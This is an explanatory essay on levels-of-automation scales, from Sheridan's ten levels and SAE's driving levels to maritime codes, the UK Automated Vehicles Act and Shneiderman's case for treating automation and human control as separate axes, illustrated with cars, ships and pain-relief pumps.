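# Levels of Automation and Human Control: Whether Machine Autonomy Must Come at Its Expense

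## How levels of automation are defined

A level of automation is a rank on a scale that runs from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. Engineers have used such scales since 1978, first for undersea robots and later for aircraft and cars. On the best-known scales, the more the machine does alone, the less the person controls. People who study how humans work with machines have long disagreed about whether this tradeoff is necessary, and the answer affects how designers build cockpits, control rooms, cars and AI systems.

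Some cars, such as those with Tesla's Autopilot, can steer within their lane and brake for the traffic ahead, but the driver has to keep watching the road. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) quotes in full the industry's 2018 definition of such a system. Under that definition, the system handles both steering and speed and switches off as soon as the driver requests it. The driver supervises it, steps in when safety requires, decides when it should be on, and does the rest of the driving. Does this driver have more or less control than the driver of an ordinary car?

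The driver arguably has less control, because they no longer make the small corrections that keep the car on the road and must guard against the mistakes of a computer whose limits are hard to know. But there is also a decent case that the driver has more control, or at least no less, because they can overrule the computer at any moment and have gained a machine that holds the lane on a long motorway trip.

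The two answers use "control" differently. Human control, in the broad sense, is a person's power to make a system do what they want and to stop or correct it. By that definition, an override gives the driver control only to the extent that they are likely to notice trouble in time to use it. Authority is the right to make a given decision or to overrule whoever made it. The driver in the example has nearly all the authority, since the car yields to any override, but may have very little control if the car drifts toward a barrier while the driver is looking elsewhere.

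The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device independently performing a function that a human used to carry out. For newer machines, a slightly wider definition is more useful, in which automation is a machine carrying out all or part of a task that a person could otherwise do. Machine autonomy is how far a machine can choose and carry out actions without a person's help or approval. The puzzle about the car is whether machine autonomy and human control are zero-sum, meaning that one can grow only as the other shrinks.

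### Ten levels for an undersea robot

The scale behind most later ones comes from a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on undersea teleoperators: robots that a person works from a distance. The original gave the person's tasks columns of their own, but the version that people usually cite is a shorter one that Sheridan published with two colleagues in 2000. The computer scientist Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reprints it. In paraphrase, it runs:

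1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer lays out the full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
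8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides everything, acts, and ignores the person.

The levels differ in what the person may still decide, veto or find out. From level 2 to level 4, the person makes every choice, and only the number of options on the screen changes. Between levels 5 and 6, there is a large change in what happens when the operator does nothing. Suppose a robot's computer selects a valve to close. The valve stays open at level 5 until the operator approves, but at level 6 it closes unless the operator objects in time, even though the robot and its software could be identical in both cases. From level 7 up, the computer acts without the operator's permission, and the levels differ only in how the operator learns of the action, if at all.

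The levels don't describe how good the computer's choices are or whether a person can stop an action that has already begun. The car in the example is hard to place because stopping such an action is the driver's main power. The car turns the wheel without the driver's approval, as at level 7 or above, but the driver can cancel what it is doing at any point, which is closer to the veto at level 6.

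Sheridan seems to have been uneasy about how people used the scale. Shneiderman quotes a remark from 2000 in which Sheridan expressed surprise at how seriously readers had taken the published descriptions. According to Canellas and Haga, Sheridan wrote in 2018 that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation".

### Four stages of a task

A single rank for a whole system hides which parts of a task are automated, because a machine may gather most of the information but make none of the decisions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has four ranks.

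The lane-holding car goes through all four stages many times a second. It acquires information when its sensors pick up the lane markings and the vehicle ahead, with no help from the driver. It analyses that information when its software works out where the car sits in the lane and how fast the gap is closing. It decides on a steering angle and a speed without the driver's input. It acts when motors turn the wheel and the brakes come on. Automation is therefore high at every stage for the narrow job of keeping lane and distance. For the rest of the driving, such as spotting a child about to step off the kerb, the driver must still watch the road, and may also have to analyse, decide and act.

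A car that only sounds a warning when a crash is likely is about as automated in its first two stages as the other car, but the driver does all of the deciding and acting. Summarizing the car's automation in a single number would mean averaging these facts or ignoring some of them. Researchers who still want one number have since used the degree of automation, which rises with the level of automation and with how late in the task it applies. Automating the action raises it more than automating the sensing.

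The paper gave designers a practical way to choose which functions to automate, and how far. Engineers call this function allocation, which means dividing the work into tasks and assigning each to a person or a machine. Designers using the model judge a choice mainly by its effects on the operator's mental workload, complacency, skills and situation awareness, because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", as Parasuraman and colleagues wrote. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A person who has lost it because the machine does the work is said to be out of the loop.

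Shneiderman grants that the stages refine the older scale but says the underlying message is still that full automation is the goal. That criticism is hard to reconcile with the model, because its main criteria are the effects on the operator, and a designer using it might well stop at level 4 for decisions. The criticism better fits the way others have used the ten levels, as steps toward full automation.

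### Six levels for cars

Cars have a scale of their own. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, first issued it in January 2014 under the number J3016. The edition that stood for five years was SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the organisation wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. A new edition came out in September 2026, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), and it rewords the short description of almost every level. Put in terms of who does what, the levels now look like this:

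| Level | Who steers and sets speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the system cannot cope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The driver | The driver | The driver is already driving |
| 1 | The system does one of the two, the driver the other | The driver, continually | The driver |
| 2 | The system does both | The driver, continually | The driver |
| 3 | The system, under defined conditions | The system | A person, after an alert or an evident malfunction |
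| 4 | The system, under defined conditions | The system | The system |
| 5 | The system, in all conditions in which humans can drive | The system | The system |

The car in the example is at Level 2. At Level 3 the person may stop watching but has to be ready to drive again. The 2021 edition describes what happens if that person fails to respond: the car falls back on a cruder measure, such as stopping in its lane. At Level 4 no such person is needed, and the system itself has to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", roughly a safe stop, even after a complete power failure. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 as the main change that year.

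The older names for Levels 1 to 5 were driver assistance, then partial, conditional, high and full driving automation. Canellas and Haga complained that the names alone showed that the scale looked only at what the automation can do. The 2026 wording partly addresses this complaint, since the short description of every level from 1 to 5 now mentions what the human must do or need not do. SAE adds that these descriptions are not the definitions, which are longer. The standard was already moving in this direction. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a tenth-anniversary account of the standard, describes it as starting with a common technical vocabulary and widening over time to recognise human roles.

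The levels correspond loosely to some standard ways of dividing work between people and machines. Level 2 is a form of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a machine, watches it work and steps in when needed. Level 3 depends on traded control, in which the person and machine take turns doing the same task. Shared control, in which both work on the same task at the same time, has no obvious place among the levels. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a review of the standard and its critics, gives the example of haptic shared control, in which the driver and computer can both sense and move the same steering wheel.

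J3016 covers only systems that do part or all of the driving on a sustained basis, so some automation has no level. Automatic emergency braking, for example, applies the brakes without the driver's input when a crash is imminent, yet a Level 0 car can have it. The boundary confuses even specialists. Kim and colleagues put lane keeping assistance at Level 1, although the standard's scope statement excludes it as a momentary intervention. They probably mean the continuous kind that centres the car in its lane.

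### What the car levels do not measure

SAE International states that J3016 "is not a safety standard". A Level 3 car is not necessarily safer or more dangerous than a Level 2 car. The levels describe the role each party is meant to play, regardless of what that party actually does. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while using cruise control still has the role of driver, despite neglecting it.

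The distinction matters after a crash. Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in March 2018 when a Tesla Model X on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. Tesla said the crash could have happened only if Huang was not paying attention. Under SAE's definitions, Huang had the driver's role whether or not he was paying attention. The levels don't measure whether people can keep up that role for hours. Canellas and Haga also note that under the 2018 edition, levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect the manufacturer's intent.

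SAE has even tried to avoid the word "control", which its 2021 edition lists as a deprecated term alongside "autonomous" and "self-driving". As Kim and colleagues note, it also calls the levels nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that the numbers label different kinds of system without ranking them. Almost nobody reads them that way, because numbers from 0 to 5 look like a ranking. Both carmakers and lawmakers now rely on the levels. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026), for example, describes mandatory Chinese safety rules for Levels 3 and 4. Shneiderman's criticism that SAE adopts an unnecessary trade-off between automation and human control is therefore fair as a description of how people use the scale, but less fair to the document itself.

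### One number for two quantities

The ten-level scale is more exposed to the charge, because its wording builds the trade-off in. Here are four of its steps, with each change told once from the machine's side and once from the person's:

| Step | Machine autonomy gained | Human control lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 to 5 | The computer may carry out its own suggestion | The person approves the action but no longer performs it |
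| 5 to 6 | The computer may act without approval | Silence now counts as consent |
| 6 to 7 | The computer may act at once | The person can no longer veto beforehand |
| 7 to 8 | The computer may act without reporting | The person has to ask in order to find out |

Each row of the scale describes a single event twice, once in terms of machine autonomy and once in terms of human control. One number therefore represents both. Autonomy rises as control falls by definition, so the scale cannot be evidence that the two trade off.

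The guarantee is weaker at the bottom of the scale. From level 1 to level 2, the computer starts to list the options, and it is hard to name anything the person has lost. They still choose, and may choose better because they see an option they would have missed. Higher up, two systems might both sit at level 7 because they act immediately and report afterwards, even though only the first lets the operator undo the action with a single button. Most people would say that the first operator has more control, but a scale with only one dimension cannot record the difference.

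Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Defenders of the single scale hold that the trade-off is real in practice and that a system's rank predicts how its operators will perform, especially when the automation fails. Shneiderman would put automation and human control on separate axes and have designers aim for systems that are high on both for most complex tasks. Other critics are less concerned with measuring either quantity and would have designers start with interdependence, the ways in which person and machine rely on each other to get a job done. Those who write about meaningful human control ask whether a system responds to the relevant human reasons and whether its conduct can be traced to a person who understands it. On this view, it may hardly matter who operates the system directly.

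## The case for a single scale

The defenders of levels of automation know the objections well, since several have spent much of their careers running experiments on the levels. Their fullest exchange with the critics was in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber, an engineer then at North Carolina State University, wrote the lead article, and other specialists replied. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, a summary of the issue, lists some of the complaints Kaber took up: designers should avoid some of the levels, the levels do not show who is responsible for an outcome, and they address the wrong design question.

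Kaber kept the framework anyway, but he wants more detailed levels, each with an account of how people respond to it when the machine works and when it doesn't. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) uses the levels of car automation as an example. His version would specify how each division of tasks affects the driver's performance, workload and situation awareness.

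Two of the commentators were closer to Kaber than to his critics. Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who proposed the four-stage model with two colleagues, argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that researchers could answer some of Kaber's doubts by simplifying the model in some places and elaborating it in others. Mica Endsley, an engineer known for her work on situation awareness, called level of automation "a key aspect" of design in the title of her article. She doesn't think it is the only one, and her slides in *Situation awareness and the future of automation* show a designer choosing which function to automate and when, as well as at what level.

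Thomas Sheridan is hard to cite in support of a single scale, because he never meant his own as a recipe for design. His book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* presents the levels as a response to a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. In the special issue, he wrote that a science of dividing work between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective" and that the design of large systems would remain mostly a matter of experience and trial and error. According to Canellas and Haga, he also singled out the US road-safety regulator's levels for cars as unsuited to their context.

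If Sheridan is right, the scale might describe systems well but still be a poor guide to building them. The other defenders want to use it for more than description. They argue that somebody must hold authority over each decision, that a system's level predicts how its operators will perform, and that designers, buyers and regulators need a short common language.

### Who has the last word

Suppose a ship's computer selects a turn to starboard to avoid a ferry, and the officer on watch wants to hold course. The ship can't do both, so the designers or the owner must settle in advance whose choice prevails. Authority over that one decision is zero-sum. The ten-level scale is a fairly good list of ways to settle it. The computer might only suggest the turn, wait for approval, allow time for a veto, or turn without waiting for the officer.

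In *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (maritime autonomous surface ships), Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) object to such levels but still hold that either the operator or the automation is in control of a ship at any given time, never both. By "control" they mean responsibility for running the ship at that moment, which is narrower than the power to stop or correct it. On their reading of the ten levels, the person is effectively in control up to level 6 and the machine from level 7. The distinctions among the first six levels describe how the operator exercises control. They conclude that autonomy doesn't come in degrees, and that under given conditions a ship either has it or lacks it.

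Their example is a ship's autopilot. In open water with no chance of a collision, the operator can leave the autopilot to sail the ship, so it is autonomous. Among obstacles it is only automatic, because someone has to keep judging whether it is still safe to use. If the owner connects an anti-collision radar that alerts the operator early enough, the autopilot is autonomous again until the alert sounds. The autopilot does the same job in all three cases, so a level assigned to the device would not reflect any of these changes.

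Instead of a level, Rødseth and Wennersberg compare two lengths of time. The maximum response time, T_MR, is how long the operator may need to understand the situation and take over safely. The minimum deadline, T_DL, is how far ahead the automation can reliably predict that it won't need the operator. Leaving the automation in control is safe only while

T_DL > T_MR.

They think an operator in a remote control centre would very likely need less than a minute, based partly on experiments with car drivers. A crew asleep on an ocean passage might need 20 minutes. The automation would then have to detect problems 20 minutes ahead, which they consider feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar.

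A defender of levels can accept all of this. When authority passes back and forth, which is called traded control, a scale can still describe each side of the handover. The number of decisions a ship involves is a harder problem. Fire protection may have to run by itself for the whole voyage, while navigation can do so only in some waters. In Kaber's summary, Neelam Naikar, another contributor to the special issue, made the related objection that levels describe who does a task but not who else could do it, even though that overlap lets a crew reorganise when circumstances change.

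The usual answer is to rank each function, or each stage of it, separately, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens did in 2000. This works, but Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning warn in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, their commentary for the special issue, that with enough separate hierarchies, researchers end up describing individual cases and can no longer offer designers general predictions. Jamieson and Skraaning study complex industrial plants, including nuclear control rooms, and are the framework's most thorough critics.

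The point about authority therefore holds for one decision at one moment. It is a good reason to rank individual decisions, but a much weaker reason to rank a whole ship.

### Whether the level predicts performance

On the ten-level scale, the trade-off between machine autonomy and human control is true by definition, so unlike a finding about how people behave, it can't turn out to be false. This is why the scale's defenders care so much about prediction.

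Their main prediction is the "lumberjack effect", named after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. As the degree of automation rises, routine performance should improve and the operator's workload should drop. But when the automation fails, performance should suffer more, because the operator has lost situation awareness. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes a similar problem, which she calls the automation conundrum, in which operators become less aware of what is going on and less likely to be able to take over as automation becomes more reliable.

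Such a prediction would help an engineer decide whether software should recommend closing a valve or close it automatically, before building either version. The defenders also don't treat the harm as unavoidable. A NASA lecture on stages and levels suggests that automation that shows operators what it is doing could improve their response to failures without losing its benefits.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the prediction holds where it matters most. The main evidence for it is a 2014 analysis that pooled 18 experiments. Fourteen of these used only students, and one of the other four gave military personnel tasks outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning grant that levels may predict performance in simple work that a student can learn in a few hours. But when they tested licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator, situation awareness rose with automation.

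Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that more research would help. To predict how people will perform at each level, designers would need large amounts of data on human performance, matched to the conditions of each new design. They quote a warning from 1985 that such data did not exist and "probably never will", and they think it has proved correct. In their view a complex plant differs in kind from a simple one, so researchers should build prototypes, watch experienced operators use them and learn from that. They think Kaber's finer levels would only add detail to a faulty concept. Kaber had argued that modelling of the levels was still in its infancy, and they replied that this was a "65-year old infancy", counting from a 1951 list of what people and machines each do better.

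Jamieson and Skraaning say that Kaber wanted to keep the levels as a design guide because they are useful and researchers have nothing better to offer. They question how useful a model can be when its predictions are poor, and they reject the idea that a theory should survive just because nobody has a replacement. They are right that the lack of an alternative is not evidence for a theory. An engineer with a deadline may still be better off with a rough guide than with none, provided that it doesn't point the wrong way. But the nuclear experiment seemed to show that the levels do point the wrong way.

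The defenders replied in 2020, after Jamieson and Skraaning had published that experiment in full. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues conceded that the pooled analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings. But they pointed out that the failure in the nuclear experiment was a valve that would not close, while the automation under test, a computerised guide to the plant's procedures, kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns automation that itself fails, so it is not surprising if a working guide helps operators, or at least does them no harm, when a valve sticks.

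This seems to be the strongest point in the reply. Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings mattered rather than what the readings were. They suspected that the experiment had too few crews to detect a difference. Still, they called the question of complex workplaces open. Their reply shows that the nuclear experiment doesn't refute the prediction, but the reply can't supply the missing evidence for it. On this exchange alone, the warning to designers of real control rooms is plausible but based mostly on laboratory experiments with students.

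### A language short enough to use

The need for a common vocabulary is easier to defend, because a vocabulary doesn't have to predict anything. A shipping company comparing two vessels can't review every function of each, and neither can a committee drafting rules for hundreds of them. Scales have spread widely in shipping for this reason. Rødseth and Wennersberg describe a four-degree scale that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, used to work out how its existing rules would apply to autonomous ships. Lloyd's Register and DNV, which set technical standards for ships, use scales of seven and five levels, respectively, to define new requirements. The commission that governs navigation on the Rhine has a six-level scale modelled on SAE's levels for cars.

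A short scale has to leave a great deal out. In *Enough Fluff* (2022), William Kaliardos of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, estimates how much SAE's six levels of driving automation omit. He starts with three driving functions: steering, setting the speed, and responding to objects and events. Each has a normal mode and a fallback mode, which makes six. Each of these may also require a judgment about whether conditions suit the function, which makes 12, and separating decisions from actions makes 24. If a designer could give each of the 24 to either the person or the machine, there would be more than 16 million arrangements, though most would be absurd. Kaliardos allows that six levels may be enough for description, which is all that SAE intends.

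Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report for the FAA on several airlines that had written a simple ladder of automation levels into their cockpit policies. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other aids on and off independently, in combinations that don't form a ladder. The airlines changed their policies so that pilots could use whatever combination suited the situation.

Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling. Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, said that a technical group had been reviewing the levels over five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone in the room found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. This was only one room, and Jamieson and Skraaning oppose the framework. The airlines are better evidence because they had used the levels in daily operations before dropping them.

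The harshest official criticism came in 2012, when a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department abandon levels of autonomy. Its members had seen the armed services, and even groups within a single service, spend time and money on competing definitions. They worried more about planners who treated the levels as a roadmap, building the computer functions for each level before moving up to the next. They thought this focused attention on the computer rather than on what people and computers could achieve together. The resulting systems were brittle, and the services needed extra staff to do what the systems couldn't.

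The task force also objected that a system can be at several levels at once, because some functions may need a person's approval while others run without it. It proposed that designers ask how work divides among the vehicle's operator, the section leader and the mission commander, and how that division changes during a mission. It also wanted them to state trade-offs openly. For example, software that gives more precise results in familiar situations may cope worse with unfamiliar ones.

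A defender of levels can reply that most of this criticism concerns misuse of them, and the task force partly agreed. It blamed the roadmaps on a misreading of Sheridan, who had meant his levels to describe how a person and a machine were interacting at a given time. Its verdict is therefore convincing against using levels as a development plan, but less so against using them as a vocabulary. The two uses are hard to separate, though, because a numbered list that ends in full automation looks like a plan even if it was not meant as one.

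By 2019 Kaber was defending a fairly modest role for the original levels. Designers would use them at the start of a project to sketch possible ways to divide the work, and would add other methods for detailed design, testing and operation. Jamieson and Skraaning, who criticize the levels, come close to the same view when they say that the abstraction may not survive beyond conceptual design. The remaining question in this part of the dispute is whether a first sketch based on levels helps designers or misleads them.

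### What the law attaches duties to

A legal category determines what people must do, so it has to be more precise than a sketch, and it matters who decides which machines belong to it. For cars, the manufacturer decides, because SAE's levels depend on the manufacturer's intent. Canellas and Haga point out that one car can also have several features at different levels.

Two companies could sell cars with identical hardware and software at different levels of automation. One calls its system a driver's aid and tells customers to watch the road, which makes it Level 2. The other assigns that job to the system, which makes it Level 3. Both could be applying the standard correctly, because the level depends on what each company commits to do, not on how well the car drives.

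There is a sensible argument for basing a car's level on its maker's stated intent. After a crash, a court will want to know who was meant to be watching the road, and the stated intent settles that in advance. But if regulation begins at a certain level, the maker can avoid it by stating a lower one. Canellas and Haga noted in 2020 that Level 2 was the highest level that many US states allowed without formal regulation. A company with a very capable system therefore had a reason to call it Level 2 and make the driver responsible for watching the road. Lawmakers can write levels into binding rules, as China has done for Levels 3 and 4, but they also need some check on what the car can do.

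The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* includes such a check without using numbered levels. A vehicle must pass a "self-driving test" with two parts. Whoever designed or adapted it must have intended a feature to let it travel autonomously, and it must be capable of doing so safely and legally. Intent alone is therefore not enough. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The Act uses "control" narrowly to mean control of the vehicle's motion. The test applies to particular places and circumstances, so a car might pass on motorways but fail in towns.

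The authorisation for each self-driving feature specifies whether it needs a "user-in-charge". SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a law firm's commentary, explains that a feature needs one if it can drive for only part of a journey. The user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so while the feature is engaged. Under section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, that person is not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives, with some exceptions. For other purposes, section 49 treats the same person as the driver. Someone could go from driver to user-in-charge and back several times on one trip while the car's SAE classification stayed the same.

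Parliament discarded the ranking, but a defender of levels could fairly say that it kept the scale's most useful boundaries. Whether anyone has to watch the road separates Level 2 from Level 3, and whether the car needs a user-in-charge roughly separates Level 3 from the levels above. The Act also adds a safety test, based on principles that must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Nobody can obtain an authorisation yet, because the government has not issued those principles. Carrilho, writing for the website Net Zero Compare in September 2026, gave 2027 as the government's target for full implementation.

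Shipping has moved in a similar direction. In May 2026 the IMO adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships, a "goal-based" code that requires them to be as safe as conventional ships (IMO 2026). An earlier IMO study had sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy. An advanced draft of the code instead used a plain definition, according to NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. It counted a ship as autonomous if its equipment or systems were "designed and proved" to operate without human assistance, whether or not it had a crew on board. Like the UK Act, this definition requires proof as well as the designer's intention.

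Under the code, the ship's master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when ashore, as Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports. This duty stays the same however much the automation does. But responsibility does not guarantee control, and a master ashore may be answerable for a ship that nobody could take over in time. Comparing T_DL with T_MR would reveal this problem, but the ship's level of automation would not.

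The voluntary code took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances*.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. A system usually falls into that class because of its use, such as screening job applicants. The oversight must then suit the system's risks, "level of autonomy" and context of use, but the article provides no scale for autonomy. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it.

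The EU aviation regulator's 2024 guidance on machine learning, which is not legally binding, comes closest to what defenders of a single scale want. It has three levels of AI: assistance to a person, teamwork with a person, and advanced automation. The higher levels differ largely in how much authority the person keeps, which is what scales describe best.

In the United States, by contrast, Kaliardos writes that the FAA's specialists do not apply automation categories when they approve an aircraft design, because the categories hide details they need. An aircraft may have hundreds of functions, and the specialists examine how each one works, how it interacts with the others and what it depends on the pilots to do.

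## The case for separate scales of automation and human control

Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, once included the single scale in one of his textbooks, as a line with human control at one end and computer automation at the other. In his 2020 paper he replaced the line with a square. Computer automation increases from left to right, human control increases from bottom to top, and a designer can aim for any point. Shneiderman usually favors the top right corner, where both are high, because he thinks such systems are more likely to be reliable, safe and trustworthy. His 2022 book, *Human-Centered AI*, makes the case at greater length.

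On a single scale from human control to full automation, a designer can give users more control only by reducing automation. Separate scales let the designer look for ways to add control to a highly automated machine. Shneiderman adds that most pilots, physicians and consumers don't care whether a computer is autonomous and want it to help them do more with less effort.

### Four quadrants and two danger zones

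A phone camera is Shneiderman's clearest example of a device high in both automation and human control. It sets the focus and aperture and corrects for shaky hands, while the user frames the picture, zooms in and decides when to take it. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can tap the person on the screen. Shneiderman also counts elevators as high in both. Passengers choose the floor, software decides where to send each car, and firefighters can take over.

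An airbag belongs at the bottom right, with high automation and low human control, because nobody has time to approve its deployment during a crash. The same goes for anti-lock brakes, pacemakers, implanted defibrillators and defensive weapons. Shneiderman accepts low human control in these cases but asks for very careful design, extensive testing, and monitoring once the devices are in wide use.

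The top left is for things people want to do themselves, such as playing the piano, cycling or baking. A machine that played the piano for them would defeat the purpose. Simple devices such as mousetraps, land mines and clocks are at the bottom left, low in both automation and human control.

A task's place in the square can change over time. Shneiderman thinks complex, poorly understood tasks need high human control, but he expects some of them to need less as people come to understand them and standardise the conditions. Elevators no longer need an operator because one shaft is much like another. In *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, Shneiderman (2022) gives the example of automatic transmissions, which worked badly at first and took decades to gain drivers' acceptance. Drivers can still override them on a steep hill or an icy road. He is closer to the people he criticises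 than he sounds, because he too expects computers to take over more as a technology matures, though he wants proof for each task first.

Two strips along the edges of the square mark danger. The strip on the far right is excessive automation, as with Boeing's MCAS, flight-control software that the 737 MAX manual did not mention. The strip along the top is excessive human control, which leaves people free to make fatal mistakes, such as driving drunk. It is hard to say where either strip begins. In 2022 Shneiderman left open the question of whether cars should be capped at 20 miles per hour above the speed limit. A cap would save many lives, but it would slow a parent rushing an injured child to hospital.

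### Pain relief in four designs

Shneiderman illustrates all four quadrants with one medical example, pain relief for patients who have had surgery or are seriously ill. He specifies the hospital's role only for the last design, though staff would normally set up the equipment in the others.

| Automation and human control | What the patient controls | What the machine controls | What the hospital controls |
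| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both low: a drip bag | Nothing | Only the regular release of a fixed amount | The drug and the amount |
| High automation, low control: a pump with sensors | Nothing | The dose, which can vary with the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from the body | The choice of pump and its settings |
| Low automation, high control: a trigger with limits | When to take a dose, and so how often and how much in total, up to the limits | Whether the limits allow another dose yet | The limits and the size of each dose |
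| Both high: a trigger with sensors and machine learning | When to ask for a dose | The size of the dose, and protection against an overdose | A control centre that watches hundreds of pumps, deals with failures and reviews the records |

The trigger with limits is already common in hospitals. Each dose starts a lockout, typically 6 to 10 minutes, during which squeezing the trigger does nothing. A patient can therefore get at most ten doses an hour with a 6-minute lockout, or six with a 10-minute lockout. A separate limit on the total dose over 1 to 4 hours can stop the doses sooner. *Patient-Controlled Analgesia in ICU* (2026), a review of the practice, adds that reaching the hourly maximum prompts staff to reassess the patient.

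Shneiderman points out that the sensors in the fully automatic pump cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. The patient supplies that information by pressing the trigger. The trigger may also protect the patient. *Safety and monitoring of patient-controlled intravenous analgesia*, a study of German hospitals, reports the argument that someone who has had too much of the drug becomes drowsy and stops pressing. If so, removing the trigger would remove a safeguard as well as a choice. This is good support for Shneiderman's general view that human control can make an automated system safer.

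It is less clear that patients gain control when the trigger gets sensors and machine learning. They can still ask for a dose, but the machine now decides its size. They also get an explanation of why the pump limits the drug. Most of the new human control goes to the staff in the control centre.

Researchers have built pumps with parts of this design. In *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia (VPIA)*, Sng, Tan and colleagues (2020) tried one on 19 women after gynaecological surgery in Singapore. Each press gave 1 mg of morphine, and the lockout started at 7 minutes. The pump then adjusted the lockout according to how often the patient got a dose and whether her oxygen level and pulse stayed normal. It paused if either crossed a safety threshold. If a reading was critically abnormal, it stopped until a doctor or nurse had checked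 the patient and restarted it.

Fourteen of the 19 women had at least one pause, and ten had an emergency stop. All of them were satisfied with the pump, and none had a serious adverse event. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the pump was safer than an ordinary one. The pump also paused if it received no readings for 15 seconds, so if a sensor slipped, the button could stop working while the patient was in pain.

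A hospital in Xi'an, China, built something closer to the control centre. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) report in *From Patient-Controlled Analgesia to Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Patient-Controlled Analgesia* that the hospital linked its pumps to a central computer in early 2018 so that staff could monitor them remotely. In the last two months of 2017, 16.02% of 1,612 surgical patients had moderate or severe pain, compared with 1% of 6,191 patients over the first eight months of 2018. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes in care, and with a drop this large, other improvements in the department probably contributed. Still, it makes sense that patients do better when staff know at once that a pump has failed. The patient's own part hardly changed, so the extra control went to the staff.

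Wang and colleagues hope for an AI system that gives the drug before pain begins, though in 2020 they knew of no reliable signal for when to give it. Such a pump might not need a trigger, which would put it back among the designs with low patient control. Wang and colleagues expect disputes over whether AI should assist with pain relief or control it.

With young children, control often passes to another person. *The Society for Pediatric Anesthesia recommendations for the use of opioids* describes pumps that a nurse or parent operates because the child can't. In one review of 10,079 children treated this way, 39 had serious adverse events that required resuscitation, and none died. Patients who control their own pump tend to stop pressing the button when too much morphine makes them drowsy, and this safeguard is presumably weaker when a parent presses it. Yet the pump would stay at the same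 point on Shneiderman's square, because the vertical axis measures human control regardless of who has it.

### From interface principles to degrees of control

Shneiderman expects designers to achieve high control mainly through the interface. He calls his rules the Prometheus Principles, after the Greek god who gave people fire. In paraphrase, they are:

- Controls work consistently, so that people can say what they want and change their minds.
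- The objects and actions that matter stay visible.
- Actions are quick, go in small steps and can be reversed.
- The system acknowledges each action.
- The system shows its progress.
- The system reports when it has finished.

A good thermostat follows most of them. It displays the room temperature and the current setting. When the resident raises the setting, the heating audibly comes on, and the temperature reading then rises. The thermostat holds the new temperature without further help.

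Reversibility is the hardest of these principles to apply to dangerous work. A photographer can delete a bad picture, but no one can take back morphine that a pump has already delivered. The pump has to rely on lockouts and dose limits, which prevent mistakes by blocking the patient's request.

By 2022 Shneiderman was recommending that designers think about degrees of control rather than levels of automation. People would choose how much help they want with each task, as drivers do when they decide whether to use automated parking. He divides driving into dozens of tasks. Parking, for example, can be highly automated, but an emergency vehicle on the road calls for full human control because the driver may have to follow a police officer's hand signals. His approach is fairly close to the four-stage model of Parasuraman and colleagues, though he puts more weight on letting the user choose.

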